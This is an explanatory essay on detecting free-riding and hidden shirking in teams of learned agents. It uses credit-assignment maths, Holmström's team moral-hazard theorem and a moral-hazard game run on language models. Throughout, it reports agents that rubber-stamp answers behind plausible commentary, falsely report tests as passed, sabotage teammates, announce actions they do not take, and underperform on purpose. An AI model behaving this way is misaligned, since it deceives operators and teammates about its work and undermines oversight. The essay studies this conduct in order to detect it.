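# Detecting free-riding and hidden shirking among cooperating learned agents

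## Teams of learned agents and the shared reward

Free-riding is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the work of producing it to others. Economists and social psychologists have long studied it among people. It can also happen in teams of artificial agents, where several programs that learned their behaviour from data or by trial and error work together on one task. The people who run such a team often score only its finished result. That score can still be high when an agent contributes nothing or shirks, which means withholding effort that its role requires and that it could have given.

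### How an agent learns from a reward

An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) describes the usual picture as a loop in which the agent acts, the environment (everything outside the agent) responds with a new situation and a number called the reward, and the agent acts again. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in every situation. In practice the policy is usually a neural network, and those probabilities are determined by its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that the agent collects more reward per run on average, where a run is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

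A policy-gradient method makes this adjustment directly. It compares the reward that followed an action with a baseline, a reference figure for how much reward to expect anyway. If the reward came in above the baseline, the method shifts the parameters so that the same action becomes more likely in the same situation. If it came in below, the action becomes less likely. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the update is

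$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $\psi$ is the parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, $G$ is the total reward from that point on, and $b$ is the baseline. The history $h$ is what the agent has observed and done so far, and $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a$ after that history. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make $a$ more likely. So the agent's only information about whether $a$ was good is the number $G-b$.

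The baseline matters more than it may seem to. Suppose action A always earns 10 and action B always earns 11. Without a baseline both numbers are positive, so whichever action the agent happens to try becomes more likely, and B's small edge shows only after a great many tries. With a baseline of 10.5, trying A makes A less likely and trying B makes B more likely, straight away. Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the learning either. Kapoor's proof comes down to one line. On average over the agent's possible actions, the baseline's share of the update is

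$$b\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h) \;=\; b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid h) \;=\; b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The proof needs $b$ to be independent of the action that the agent took. It allows $b$ to depend on other things, and in a team these can include what the teammates did at the same moment, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out. Several ways of measuring an agent's contribution rest on that freedom.

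A cruder baseline is common for language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, and $b$ is the average reward of those attempts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, describes an update that uses this kind of baseline.

### Game teams and language-model teams

In game and robot teams, each agent controls one body or one game piece. *SMACv2* (2022), a benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II, is a standard test for such teams. Amato also mentions teams of mobile warehouse robots and aerial delivery teams. The number of agents normally stays fixed, each agent chooses from a limited set of moves, and the agents learn the task together through reinforcement learning.

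A language-model team consists of models with roles, though a single model can play every role under different instructions. In the maths team of *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a Reasoner gives guidance, an Actor turns it into a candidate solution, and a Verifier cross-checks that solution and gives the final answer. The verifier in *Dr. MAS* (2026) is told to go through a solver's reasoning step by step and end with a verdict of "approve" or "reject".

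Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists how these teams differ from older ones: their actions are text, they can create more agents during a run, and a run can last thousands of steps. Kimi K2.5 has an orchestrator agent that splits up a task and assigns the parts. It can start up to 100 subagents, and in the next version, K2.6, up to 300. Anthropic had sixteen copies of its model Claude build a C compiler together. Nobody will read everything the agents write at that scale.

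Many language-model teams never train as a team, which matters for diagnosis. Amato gives AutoGen and MetaGPT as examples of systems in which developers write the protocol by hand and the agents don't optimise any reward. Operators can look at the team's score, but the agents don't learn from it. If one of those agents does nothing useful, the cause must be the model's earlier training, its instructions or the way the roles fit together. Kimi K2.5 is an intermediate case, because its orchestrator learns from the team's results while its subagents stay frozen.

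### One reward and many partial views

Where a team does train together, the simplest arrangement is a shared reward: one score for the team's result, which every agent receives in full as its training signal. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by this feature. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, write it out for a pair of language models, a Thinker that produces intermediate reasoning and a Solver that produces the answer:

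$$r_1 = r_2 = R_{\text{joint}}.$$

The other standard feature is partial observation, meaning that each agent acts on its own limited view of the situation. A unit in a battle game, for example, sees only its local surroundings. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a research team in which a main agent sends out subagents to search for evidence. Each subagent works in a separate context and returns only a report. A verifier checks whether the report is supported before it goes back, but the main agent cannot directly observe how thorough the search was.

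The same formal description covers both kinds of team. Amato describes recent work in which an agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is its complete response, and all the agents share one joint reward. The update rule above applies in the same way to a language model that writes a plan and a robot that lifts a box.

Agents on a team do not have to share a reward. *MarsRL* (2025) gives each role its own. The solver earns a positive reward if its solution matches a reference answer, the corrector if its refined solution does, and the verifier if it judges the solution correctly. This works because each role's output can be checked against the reference answer. It is much less clear what a planner's output could be checked against.

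Separate rewards can also give agents an incentive to act against the team's interest. Du and colleagues give the example of football players who all want to win but also collect a bonus for each goal they score, and so may shoot when they should pass. Under a fully shared reward there is no such bonus, and an agent gains nothing by letting its teammates down unless it is penalized for effort.

A shared reward also has the advantage of pushing each agent, on average, in the direction that improves the whole team's performance, as Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. But each agent's update is noisy, because it depends on every teammate's luck as well as its own.

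### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment is working out how much each agent, or each of its actions, contributed to the team's result. A single agent already faces a version of this problem, because a reward at the end of a long run may be due to a move near the beginning. In a team, it is also necessary to work out which agent's move earned the reward. Du and colleagues describe a basic case in which one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, and the team receives a single reward that doesn't separate their contributions. They add that partial observation makes the problem harder, because an agent lacks reliable information about what its teammates were doing.

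Wu and colleagues point out that in language-model teams, a successful run can contain misleading subagent reports that the main agent overcame, and a failed run can contain good evidence that the main agent never used. If every agent receives the team's signal, training then reinforces the misleading report and discourages the useful one. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* gives ambiguous credit, along with unstable training, as a reason for freezing the subagents, because a right answer doesn't show that every subagent worked well and a wrong answer doesn't show that they all failed. Li and colleagues found pairings on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, in which the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help. Under a shared reward, the Thinker in such a pair is still fully rewarded whenever the answer is right.

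Longer runs probably make this harder. Zhang argues that as one final reward covers more decisions, the part reflecting any single decision becomes hard to tell from noise. The argument is informal, without a proof or a rate, but it fits the instability that *Dr. MAS* documents when a standard single-agent method is used unchanged in multi-agent training.

Training on the shared reward alone may sacrifice less performance than one would expect, at least in small teams. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, it raised the MATH500 score of a pair of small models from 46.4% to 78.0%. Replacing the shared reward with one that estimates the Thinker's own contribution brought the score to 79.4%. Across the four models in that comparison, the replacement added 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, but the shared reward did better on some other test sets. Wu and colleagues, with a larger and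 more varied team, gained 2.49 points on a web-search benchmark over training with shared credit, and the longest chain of steps in a run became 24.5% shorter. These improvements are useful, but a team can evidently learn a great deal from a reward that carries almost no information about who did what, so a good team score is weak evidence that all the members are working.

### A team of four

A hypothetical team has four language-model agents. A planner breaks each task into steps, a solver works out an answer, and two checkers each read the answer and either approve it or send it back. Together they get 80% of tasks right. In training, all four agents receive the same reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

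Suppose the planner habitually hands over a blank page, and the solver does as well without a plan as with one. Take the team's average reward, 0.8, as the baseline. The planner's update then has weight $1-0.8=0.2$ after each success, which makes a blank page more likely, and $0-0.8=-0.8$ after each failure, which makes one less likely. There are four successes for every failure, and $4\times 0.2-0.8=0$, so the updates cancel in the long run. A lucky streak will strengthen the habit for a while and an unlucky one will weaken it, but nothing consistently pushes the planner to start planning unless it happens to try a plan that changes the team's results.

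An outside observer is in no better position. An 80% success rate fits a team whose solver would reach 80% alone, with the other three agents adding nothing. This is plausible, since Amato cites a complaint that most benchmarks for language-model agents contain tasks that one agent could finish alone. The same rate fits a team whose solver gets barely half the tasks right and whose checkers correct enough of its mistakes to reach 80%. The checkers might catch exactly the same mistakes, so that the team could lose either one without effect, but not both. The planner might even be doing harm that the checkers then repair. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how smaller groups of the four would perform, which the full team's score doesn't show (Ben-Gal and Tong prove a general result of this kind).

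Reading the agents' messages helps to detect shirking but can miss some of it. When the solver's answer is right, a checker that approves everything without looking gives the same verdict as a careful one. If the careless checker has also learned to write plausible commentary before its verdict, a reader who samples a few successful runs may well believe it is doing its job.

So an agent can sit idle in a team that performs well, and both the training signal and the team's score may fail to show it. Why would an agent stop contributing, and how could anyone detect it?

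## Different ways of not contributing

Management researchers long treated shirking, social loafing and free-riding as separate subjects. Kidwell and Bennett (1993), in *Employee Propensity to Withhold Effort*, argued that all three are forms of withholding effort and differ mainly in the setting or the reason. That account works for employees, but describing artificial agents takes more terms, because they can also fail to contribute without withholding anything. An agent may be too weak for the job, it may duplicate work a teammate already does, or training may have left it idle.

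### The terms

Free-riding requires a benefit that others are producing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, each member has an incentive not to contribute because what it receives depends mainly on what the others do, it would probably lose more by contributing than it would gain, and its choice has little effect on theirs. If everyone reasons this way and the group produces nothing, there is a free rider problem but no free-riding. The benefit also has to reach the agent. An agent in training receives the shared reward. A language model whose developers never train it on the team's results receives nothing from them, so the term "free-riding" fits it only loosely, unless its instructions give it a payoff to pursue.

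Shirking is failing to do the work one's role requires, and it can happen without a team, as when a night guard who works alone sleeps through the shift. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task in a group than one would alone, so showing it requires a comparison with solo work. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, distinguishes it from coordination loss, in which people pulling a rope at slightly different moments lose force even if each pulls as hard as possible. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea of social loafing to language models as "cognitive loafing". The comparison with solo work is easier to arrange for a model than for a person, because the model can do the same task twice with no memory of the first attempt.

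An agent is lazy if training under a shared reward has left it inactive or doing only trivial things, whether or not effort carries a penalty. Kapoor credits the term "lazy agent" to a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues. Its meaning has varied since. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) calls agents lazy when they don't contribute to the team's objective, possibly because they never learned whether they caused the reward. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses "laziness" to mean that badly behaving agents collect reward for their teammates' good behaviour. This is a fault in how the reward is divided, and even a very active agent could benefit from it.

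Two further terms describe only an agent's effect. A null agent adds nothing to any combination of its teammates. A redundant agent adds nothing to the full team but would add something if certain teammates were missing. Inability means the agent can't do what its role requires, whatever approach it takes. Sabotage means working against the team's result. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) planted a saboteur in a cooking game with four language-model players. A hidden instruction made one player divert half-prepared ingredients to out-of-the-way tables, so that its teammates had further to walk.

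One agent can fit several of these terms, because they don't all describe the same thing. "Null" and "redundant" describe an agent's effects, "shirking" describes its conduct relative to its role, and "lazy" partly describes how it became inactive. A lazy agent may also be null, and a shirking agent may also be redundant.

### Four questions

Effort takes a person's time or tires them. For a learned agent, the sensible equivalent is anything that lowers the quantity its training rewards or its instructions tell it to pursue. Long answers cost the operator money, but they count against the agent only if its reward or instructions penalize length. The penalty can also be accidental. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a training formula that divides each update by the number of turns in the run. It showed that the formula tends to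 favour shorter runs over longer ones with the same final reward, and runs with blank or merely summarizing replies were shorter early in training.

Whether an agent could have done better depends on what one holds fixed. If its parameters are fixed, then in one sense it could not have acted differently, except by chance. A more useful question is whether the same agent does the work under other conditions, such as alone, with different instructions, or at an earlier stage of training. In the two-agent team that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent responsible for detailed reasoning had substantial influence before training and much less afterwards. Instructions against trivial replies restored part of that influence, so inability can't be the whole explanation for the agent's blank replies.

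An agent may be contributing nothing if the group's average result would be the same without it. Social psychologists call a member dispensable to the degree that the group would succeed without that member's effort. The average must cover many runs, because luck may decide a single one. The comparison is with the group missing that agent, rather than with a group that has a well-behaved replacement. Heo and colleagues tuned their planted agents to break their roles about 30% of the time. Such an agent still does some useful work, so removing it might worsen the kitchen's results.

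Identifiability is whether others can tell an individual's contribution apart from the group's output.

Three of these questions correspond to the sources of low effort that Shepperd lists for human groups. People hold back when contributing is too burdensome, when the group seems able to manage without them, or when hard work is likely to go unnoticed. Shepperd's review leaves out losses unrelated to motivation, which the question about doing better covers. In the table, "either" means the term leaves the answer open.

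| | Does effort cost the agent anything? | Could it have done better? | Would the result change without it? | Can others see what it did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Yes | Yes | No, if it gives nothing at all | Either |
| Shirking | Usually | Yes | Depends on how much it still does | Usually not |
| Social loafing | Usually | Yes, as its solo work shows | Usually, since it still does something | Usually not |
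| Lazy agent | Not necessarily | Usually, with other training or instructions | Little, or for the better | Either |
| Null agent | Either | Either | No, whichever teammates are present | Either |
| Redundant agent | Either | Either | Not in the full team, but yes without certain teammates | Either |
| Inability | Either | No | Either | Either |
| Sabotage | Either | Yes | Usually, for the better | Usually not |

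### Hard cases

A goalkeeper who never touches the ball still contributes, partly by deterring shots that the opponents would have taken from anywhere if the goal were empty. A test would miss this if it deleted the goalkeeper from the record and left everyone else's moves as they were, so it has to let the opponents react to the goalkeeper's absence. The goalkeeper's conduct also matters, because the role requires standing in the right place and watching the play. A goalkeeper who dozes against the post is shirking, even if no shot comes and the final score is the same.

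Suppose the second of the two checkers in the hypothetical team of four reads every answer carefully but makes a difference only when the first fails. If the first never fails, the second is a redundant agent, but it isn't shirking, because it does everything its role requires. If the first sometimes fails, the team's average result would be a little worse without the second, so the second isn't redundant in the strict sense. Whether the second counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the runs under study include failures by the first, and a week of logs may well contain none.

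A checker that copies the first one's verdict can look exactly like this backup while the first checker is present and correct, because removing either the copier or the backup leaves the result the same. They differ when the first checker is missing or wrong, because the copier then has no verdict to repeat or repeats a bad one. A copier that starts reading answers properly once it is alone is redundant. One that contributes nothing alone is null if it also contributes nothing to the rest of the team. If the copier's role calls for an independent check and it skips the reading to save effort, it is shirking. If training simply left it copying, without saving it any effort, it is a lazy agent. In both cases, the operator sees two approvals but has only one piece of evidence, and the score doesn't reflect this loss.

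An agent that reports a test it never ran gives a false account of its work, and it may also have shirked. If the testing tool was available, the agent shirked, whether or not the code would have passed. If the tool was broken, the agent withheld no effort, but the report is still false. An operator can establish that the test is missing without knowing whether the report was a deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, reserves that word for an agent that misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A language model could write "all tests pass" without such a picture, because that sentence usually follows finished code. The false report can do more damage than the missing test if it leads a teammate to skip a test of its own.

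An agent too weak for its role can produce the same poor output as one that shirks, even though it withholds no effort. The fault lies with whoever assigned the role. Circumstances can also block a capable agent. In *The Phantom Agent*, a law article, Gervais and Nay (2026) had an AI agent try to build a small web server fifty times while the environment presented missing software, permission errors and other obstacles. In several of the runs that counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code that met the substantive requirements, but the obstacles kept the code from running. The completion rate alone would have made these runs look like failures of ability. Models can also underperform on purpose, so a poor score doesn't prove inability.

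### Three senses of "hidden"

"Hidden shirking" may mean that nobody observed the work, that the members' outputs are pooled, or that the output is made to look like work, and each problem calls for a different remedy.

In Wu and colleagues' team of research agents, a subagent's work is unobserved because the main agent reads its report but can't watch the search. A trace, which records the messages, tool calls and other events in a run, largely removes this kind of concealment if someone reads it.

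When agents pool their outputs, an observer may see the actions without knowing who took them. The volunteers in the loafing experiments that Shepperd reviews shouted and clapped together, and the group's noise didn't show who was making it. The same problem arises in software when several agents edit one document without signing their changes. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built it into a game in which language models post anonymous warnings to a public board. Labelling each contribution solves this problem but doesn't address the other ways of not contributing.

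Disguised output is the most troublesome way of not contributing for language models, because they produce fluent commentary so easily. One of the planted agents in the cooking game would announce that it was handling the pot and then do something else. A full trace with every line signed would contain that announcement, so a reader would have to compare it with what happened in the kitchen to see that it was false. The other players could do this fairly quickly, because the next view of the board contradicted the claim.

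An agent can escape notice without hiding its actions. Heo and colleagues planted three kinds of misbehaviour in a kitchen where all the players could see one another's recent actions. When one player diverted ingredients to distant tables, its teammates took roughly 30 action steps longer to remark on the disruption than they did with the other two kinds. None of its individual moves looked wrong, and the damage appeared only in the kitchen's overall progress.

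### Can a learned policy shirk at all?

Some people will object to the word "shirking" because it suggests a decision to withhold effort, and a trained network may not be the kind of thing that makes decisions.

1. To shirk is to withhold effort intentionally.
2. To do something intentionally, an agent must want an outcome, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief.
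3. A learned policy has no wants or beliefs. It only maps observations to actions.
4. So a learned policy does nothing intentionally.
5. So a learned policy cannot shirk.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The second premise is the legal philosopher Duff's definition of intention, which Ashton and Franklin (2025) quote in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a stricter definition, "choice with commitment", which requires the agent to work out how to reach its aim and track whether it is succeeding. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that there is no agreed formal definition, and that one well-known textbook calls the search for one "the road to hell".

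Most of the argument has been about the third premise. Ashton and Franklin accept that the simplest trained policies pick actions by something like lookup, without reflection. They reply that Duff's definition doesn't mention planning, and that people often act intentionally out of habit. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) adds that training a system only to reduce its errors could still produce, as a by-product, internal states that function as beliefs, and treats the question as largely empirical. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that agents built on language models would have beliefs and desires under a theory that defines mental states by dispositions to behave and think, but might not under one tied to the details of human psychology.

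Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that behaving as if it had goals does not settle whether a system has intentions, and that fluent language makes people too ready to assume a mind. The third premise seems fairly safe for a small game-playing policy, but it is less safe for a language-model agent that writes out a plan and revises it when something breaks. In the web-server runs, the agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and it never changed its objective.

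Shirking can be defined by capability, role and response to incentives, without assuming that the agent has a mind. On this definition, an agent shirks when its role requires some work, it was able to do that work in the circumstances, it did less, and it would have done more if the work had been less burdensome or better rewarded. The last condition distinguishes withheld effort from a random lapse and from the inactivity of a lazy agent that saves nothing by being idle. All four conditions can be tested.

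The law already works this way in places. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that current AI agents lack human-like intentions and propose holding them to objective standards of conduct, as in negligence law, where the test is whether someone took reasonable care, whatever they had in mind. The responsibility then falls on the people who build and use the system. Gervais and Nay also look to conduct, from which they infer legal intent. They reject both the claim that AI behaviour can never count as intentional and the proposal to treat AI systems as persons.

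A functional definition of shirking may be too broad. Suppose a heater can keep a room at 20 degrees and has the job of doing so whatever the tariff, but switches itself off when electricity is expensive. By this definition it shirks, which sounds odd mainly because the ordinary word implies blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the usual moral complaint against free riders is unfairness, and it makes little sense to accuse a heater of being unfair. Without the blame, calling an agent a shirker only predicts that it will do less when the work is no longer worthwhile. Heo and colleagues are more cautious and decline to apply the human categories of loafer and free rider to their agents, because those categories rest on social and mental mechanisms that the agents don't share. That is a good reason not to import explanations from psychology, but the prediction can still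 be tested.

Malenfant tested whether models would help a teammate at their own expense. In the game, a model could collect a small reward for itself or pay to uncover a hazard that threatened a teammate, and the experiment varied how much of the team's gain went to the model that paid. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. This is a clear response to incentives, and not paying would count as shirking in any role that required the check. Fable 5 understood the payoffs just as well but still paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, so a model that knows a task isn't in its interest won't necessarily skip it.

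## Hidden effort and divided rewards

Economists would expect a self-interested worker to behave as GPT-5.6 Sol did. An agent has reason to give too little effort when others get most of the benefit and can't see its effort, an incentive economists call moral hazard. They developed the theory to study firms and partnerships, and not all of its assumptions apply to AI teams.

### Why no division of the output works

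The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz set out the problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), using the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. Nobody can tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much each man contributed, because the output isn't the sum of two separate outputs. If their pay depends on the total, a man who eases off gets the full benefit of working less but bears only part of the resulting loss in pay. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was a monitor who keeps whatever remains after wages, and so has a reason to watch the workers carefully. As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, a monitor who knew exactly who did what could pay each worker just enough to get their best effort and keep the rest as profit.

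In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström proved that no rule for dividing a team's output can get the members to work as hard as they should, given four main premises. Effort is hidden, so pay can depend only on total output. The members divide all of that output among themselves. They interact only once. And production is smooth, meaning effort can vary by small amounts and each small change in effort changes output a little.

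Suppose to begin with that effort is all or nothing, costs an agent 1 and adds 3 to the team's output. In a team of two that shares output equally, working pays, because the agent gets 1.5 back. In a team of four the agent gets only 0.75 back and loses 0.25 by working. If all four work, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2, but if one stays idle while the other three work, the idle one gets 9/4 = 2.25. Each member does better by staying idle whatever the others do, and if all four act on this they end up with nothing. (Public goods games, which economists run in laboratories, have the same structure.)

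The team of two has no problem here only because effort is all or nothing. Suppose instead that members can choose any amount of effort, and that each unit still adds 3 to the team's reward, but $a$ units subtract $a^2/2$ from the member's own payoff, so each further unit subtracts more than the last. The team does best if each member exerts 3 units, because any effort beyond that subtracts more than it adds. With equal shares, each member exerts only 1.5 units in a team of two and 0.75 in a team of four.

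An equal split is only one possible rule, and the theorem covers all of them. Write $x$ for the team's output, $a_i$ for agent $i$'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ for what that effort costs the agent, and $s_i(x)$ for what the rule pays the agent when output is $x$. Effort is at the best level for the team when the last bit costs exactly what it adds:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

The agent, however, compares the cost with its own pay, and stops where

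$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations can hold only if $s_i'(x)=1$, so each agent's pay must rise by one unit when output rises by one. Total pay for $n$ agents would then have to rise by $n$ units, but the team has only one extra unit to divide, so the rule can't exist if $n$ is greater than 1.

In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in the original proof, Border (2004) calls this short argument a "fake proof". It covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, and a team might prefer a rule under which pay jumps, such as a heavy fine for missing a target. The full proof covers jumps too. Suppose output falls short by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any of the $n$ members could have caused the shortfall by easing off, and nobody can tell who did. To deter them all, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least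 as much as that member would have gained by easing off. At the best level of effort, that gain is about $\varepsilon$ for each member, because the burden of the last bit of effort equals the value of the output it adds. So the rule has to cut total pay by about $n\varepsilon$, but the team has only $\varepsilon$ less to share. Fines don't solve this, because under full division one member's fine has to become another member's bonus.

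### The outsider who keeps the money

The problem disappears if the team can throw money away or give it to someone outside. Border's simple scheme pays each member more than the effort costs if output reaches the best level, and pays nobody otherwise. In the all-or-nothing team of four, the rule could pay each member 2.5 if output reaches 12, for a total of 10, with the other 2 going to an outsider. A member who stayed idle would save 1 in effort and lose 2.5 in pay.

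If one member stays idle anyway, output is 9, and the outsider keeps all of it. The scheme needs an outsider because four partners on their own would be tempted to share the 9 units, and the threat of losing them wouldn't deter anyone who expected that. Holmström saw this as a new role for a firm's owner, who can run incentive schemes that don't pay out everything the team makes. VoxEU points out that shareholders who never check on anyone can fill the role. A later paper, *Monitoring Teams*, notes that under certain conditions, including indifference to risk, an owner who sees only the team's total output can do as well as one who sees each member's contribution.

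The scheme has two weaknesses. First, universal idleness is also an equilibrium, a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour, because an agent who expects the others to stay idle cannot reach 12 alone. Second, the outsider could profitably bribe a member to stop working, since one idle member raises the outsider's take from 2 to 9 at a net loss to that member of only 1.5.

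### Do the premises hold for AI teams?

The premise of full division usually fails in training, which helps the designer. A training reward is only a number, so a designer can give the same number to every agent. In the team of four, each agent can receive the full 3 for an effort that costs it 1, which gives it the slope of 1 in the derivation. Total payouts then rise by 12 when output rises by 3, which would ruin a partnership but adds no expense to a training run. A shared reward therefore removes the incentive problem even when effort is costly to the agent, though training may still leave agents inactive for other reasons.

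The incentive to shirk returns when an agent faces a private charge for effort and the reward is divided, and both conditions are necessary. The charge could be a penalty for tokens or time, or a local reward that the agent gives up while it helps a teammate. Suppose effort adds 3 to the team's reward and carries a charge of 1. An agent that receives the full 3 still gains by working, but one that receives a quarter share of 0.75 does not. Without the charge, even the quarter share would make effort worthwhile. Together, the two conditions recreate the incentive problem of a partnership. A designer could do this by accident, for example by splitting a fixed bonus among the agents to reflect their contributions and adding a length penalty to save money.

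Dividing the reward is hard to avoid when agents are paid in real money. If agents from different companies work on one job for a fixed fee, their shares must add up to the fee. Malenfant cites work by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen on a simple case with a single supplier. A company that sells generated text can quietly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer expects. They propose a contract that ties payment to measured quality.

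Hidden effort is a matter of degree. An operator can count an agent's tokens exactly, so the cost of its work is often more visible than it is for a person, but the count doesn't show whether the agent checked anything. It may help to measure the output in several ways. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a rule can divide everything and still produce the best effort, in almost all cases, if

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{n-1} < m,$$

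where $d_i$ is the number of separate choices agent $i$ makes about its effort and $m$ is the number of separate measures of output. With one measure and one choice each, the condition becomes $n/(n-1)<1$, which never holds, in line with Holmström. With four agents and two measures it becomes $4/3<2$, which does. Roughly, different members' shirking leaves different patterns across the measures, so the rule can fine the possible culprits and pay the fines to someone whom the pattern clears. A software team with separate scores for speed and correctness might meet the condition on paper. It would also need to know in advance how each agent's effort moves each score, which is a lot to ask of language models.

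Repeated interaction can also discourage shirking among people. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) treats it as one of two standard remedies, alongside the outsider. Team members who will meet again can promise bonuses and have a reason to honour them. Language-model agents, however, often begin each task with no memory of the last one. Training repeats the task many thousands of times, but an agent can't punish a teammate for shirking on an earlier task unless the agent's input includes a record of it.

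The proof assumes that effort varies smoothly. How long an agent searches or how carefully it reads is close to continuous, but some choices in AI teams are all or nothing, such as whether to run a test, and an equal share may be enough to motivate those in a small team. The proof also assumes that agents are indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmström's scheme doesn't generally work on people who dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one after a poor result, and showed that it can sometimes produce the best effort without an outsider. That contract is unlikely to help with trained agents, because an agent that learns to maximize its average reward is indifferent to risk in that reward, so the contract's risk doesn't add to the deterrent.

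All of this assumes that agents pursue their own payoffs. A language model told its payoffs in a prompt may or may not pursue them, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Malenfant built a text game to test this. In the basic version, each of two agents has a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. One agent's options might be worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, with the 13 unsafe, so the right choice is the 8. Only an agent's partner can uncover which option on its list is unsafe.

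After reading the lists, each agent chooses between answering an easy question for a local reward of 0.35 and making a query. The query reduces its reward by 0.10 and reveals the unsafe option on its partner's list. An agent that queried can then post an anonymous warning on a public board. Finally, each agent reads the board and chooses from its own list. An agent that chooses correctly earns 0.15, and if both choose correctly, each earns another 0.50.

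Suppose an agent chooses correctly only if its partner queries and warns it. The payoffs to one agent are then as follows.

| | Partner queries | Partner takes the local reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent queries** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Agent takes the local reward** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Querying is the better choice only if the agent is at least 90% sure that its partner will query too. The incentives depend on how much reward an agent gives up to query. Below 0.15, mutual querying is stable because neither agent gains by stopping. Above 0.30, both do better by taking the local reward. Between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair does best if both query, but each agent gains by leaving the querying to the other, which is Holmström's problem.

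Suppose querying reduces an agent's reward by 0.20. If both agents query, each gets 0.45. If one switches to the local reward, it gets 0.50 and its partner gets −0.20. Full sharing removes the incentive to switch by giving each agent the pair's average, which the switch would lower from 0.45 to 0.15. But if both agents have already settled on the local reward, each gets 0.35, and the average also drops to 0.15 if only one starts to query. Full sharing therefore ends the conflict of interest but can leave a team stuck at the lower reward, because both agents must change to improve it.

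Malenfant ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, models played the whole game together at nine different prices. The second isolated the private incentive. A scripted partner always cooperated, so the team succeeded if and only if the model queried, and the model's share of the gain varied. Success was worth 1 in total to the pair. A model with a share $\alpha$ therefore gained $\alpha$ by querying, and gave up the local reward of 0.35 and the price $k$. Querying broke even at

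$$\alpha = 0.35 + k.$$

At a price of 0.10 per query, for example, the model needed 45% of the gain. With a smaller share, a query left the model worse off even though it still benefited the pair.

The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the model queried. The first four columns of figures come from the full game and the last two from the scripted game. In the scripted game, "just below" means a private loss of 0.05 and "just above" means a private gain of 0.05.

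| Model | Price 0 | Price 0.15 | Price 0.30 | Price 0.40 | Just below break-even | Just above break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 98.9 | 70.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9 | 35.6 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7 | 52.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 | over 50 | over 50 |
| Fable 5 | 55.6 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | over 50 | over 50 |

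Three of the models followed the break-even line closely in the scripted game. Across the nine prices, the share at which Sol began to query was off by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Muse and Fable usually paid even at a loss. Better arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference, since all five models ranked the payoffs correctly at least 99.7% of the time.

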